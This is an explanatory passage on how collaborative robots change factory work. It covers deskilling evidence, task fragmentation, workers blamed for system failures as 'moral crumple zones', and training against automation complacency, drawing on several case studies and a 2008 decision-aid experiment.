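Riso and Adascalitei describe the evidence that technology deskills workers as ambiguous and contradictory, and the case studies are also mixed. The company that automated sewing stopped training people to use the industrial sewing machine because it did not expect to need that skill. The excavator's operators had to keep their skills because the system could not handle every situation. Eleven of the 17 Dutch operators said their work now drew on a wider range of skills, and none said it drew on fewer. However, most of the operators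 interviewed programmed the cobot, and people in the simplified jobs might have answered differently.

More demanding work can also be a burden. Companies in the EU-OSHA cases reported that workers had to learn new skills quickly while their routines were changing, and that older workers found this harder. Some people preferred a predictable routine and did not want a supervisory job. Heinold and colleagues also found that work could become more fragmented, with workers switching between tasks more often and getting less satisfaction from completing them.

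These drawbacks have to be weighed against the relief robots can give workers. A worker who no longer lifts two tonnes a day may gladly accept some extra task-switching. At one Dutch firm, a welding cobot let people with weakened eyesight keep a job they could no longer do alone. Another company in the EU-OSHA cases used an automated handling system to reduce night work.

Responsibility is harder to trade off. Heinold and colleagues point out that someone who moves from assembling a product to supervising a machine has less control over the pace and quality of the work but may still be responsible for the result. Suppose the arm brings the cover early, the worker rushes the last check, and the gearbox fails at the customer's site. The record will show that the worker confirmed the gears, but may not show that the arm's timing left four seconds for a check that takes ten. The anthropologist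 Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

A fair job description would therefore list the decisions the worker is responsible for and guarantee enough time to make them. If the company wants the worker to vouch for every gearbox, the arm has to wait until the worker has checked it, even when that lowers output.

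### What training improves

Information and experience seem to reduce fear. Workers at the Portuguese factory initially worried that the sewing cobot might hurt them. The company reports that their attitudes improved after it explained the safety features and they had worked with the machine, but it is unclear how much each contributed. Reducing fear is useful only as long as the robot is safe.

In seven of the Dutch firms, operators had reservations about trusting the cobot, mostly because they had seen robots go wrong. In four of those seven, operators still became less aware of the station. Knowing that a robot can fail evidently does not ensure that people keep checking it, especially when they have work to do elsewhere in the building.

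Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of experience in a 2008 experiment, *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Twenty-four people used a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment used a simulation rather than a robot, but it is better evidence than a company's impression that its training went well.

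Most workplaces Riso and Adascalitei studied required no specific qualification to work with advanced equipment. Neither they nor the other workplace researchers measured whether training helps people anticipate an adaptive arm or recover from its mistakes. A gearbox company could test this by giving half of its new workers practice with staged failures, such as a cover that arrives too soon or an arm that stops halfway through a job. It could then compare how quickly both groups notice and correct a similar failure a month later, and again after the next software update.
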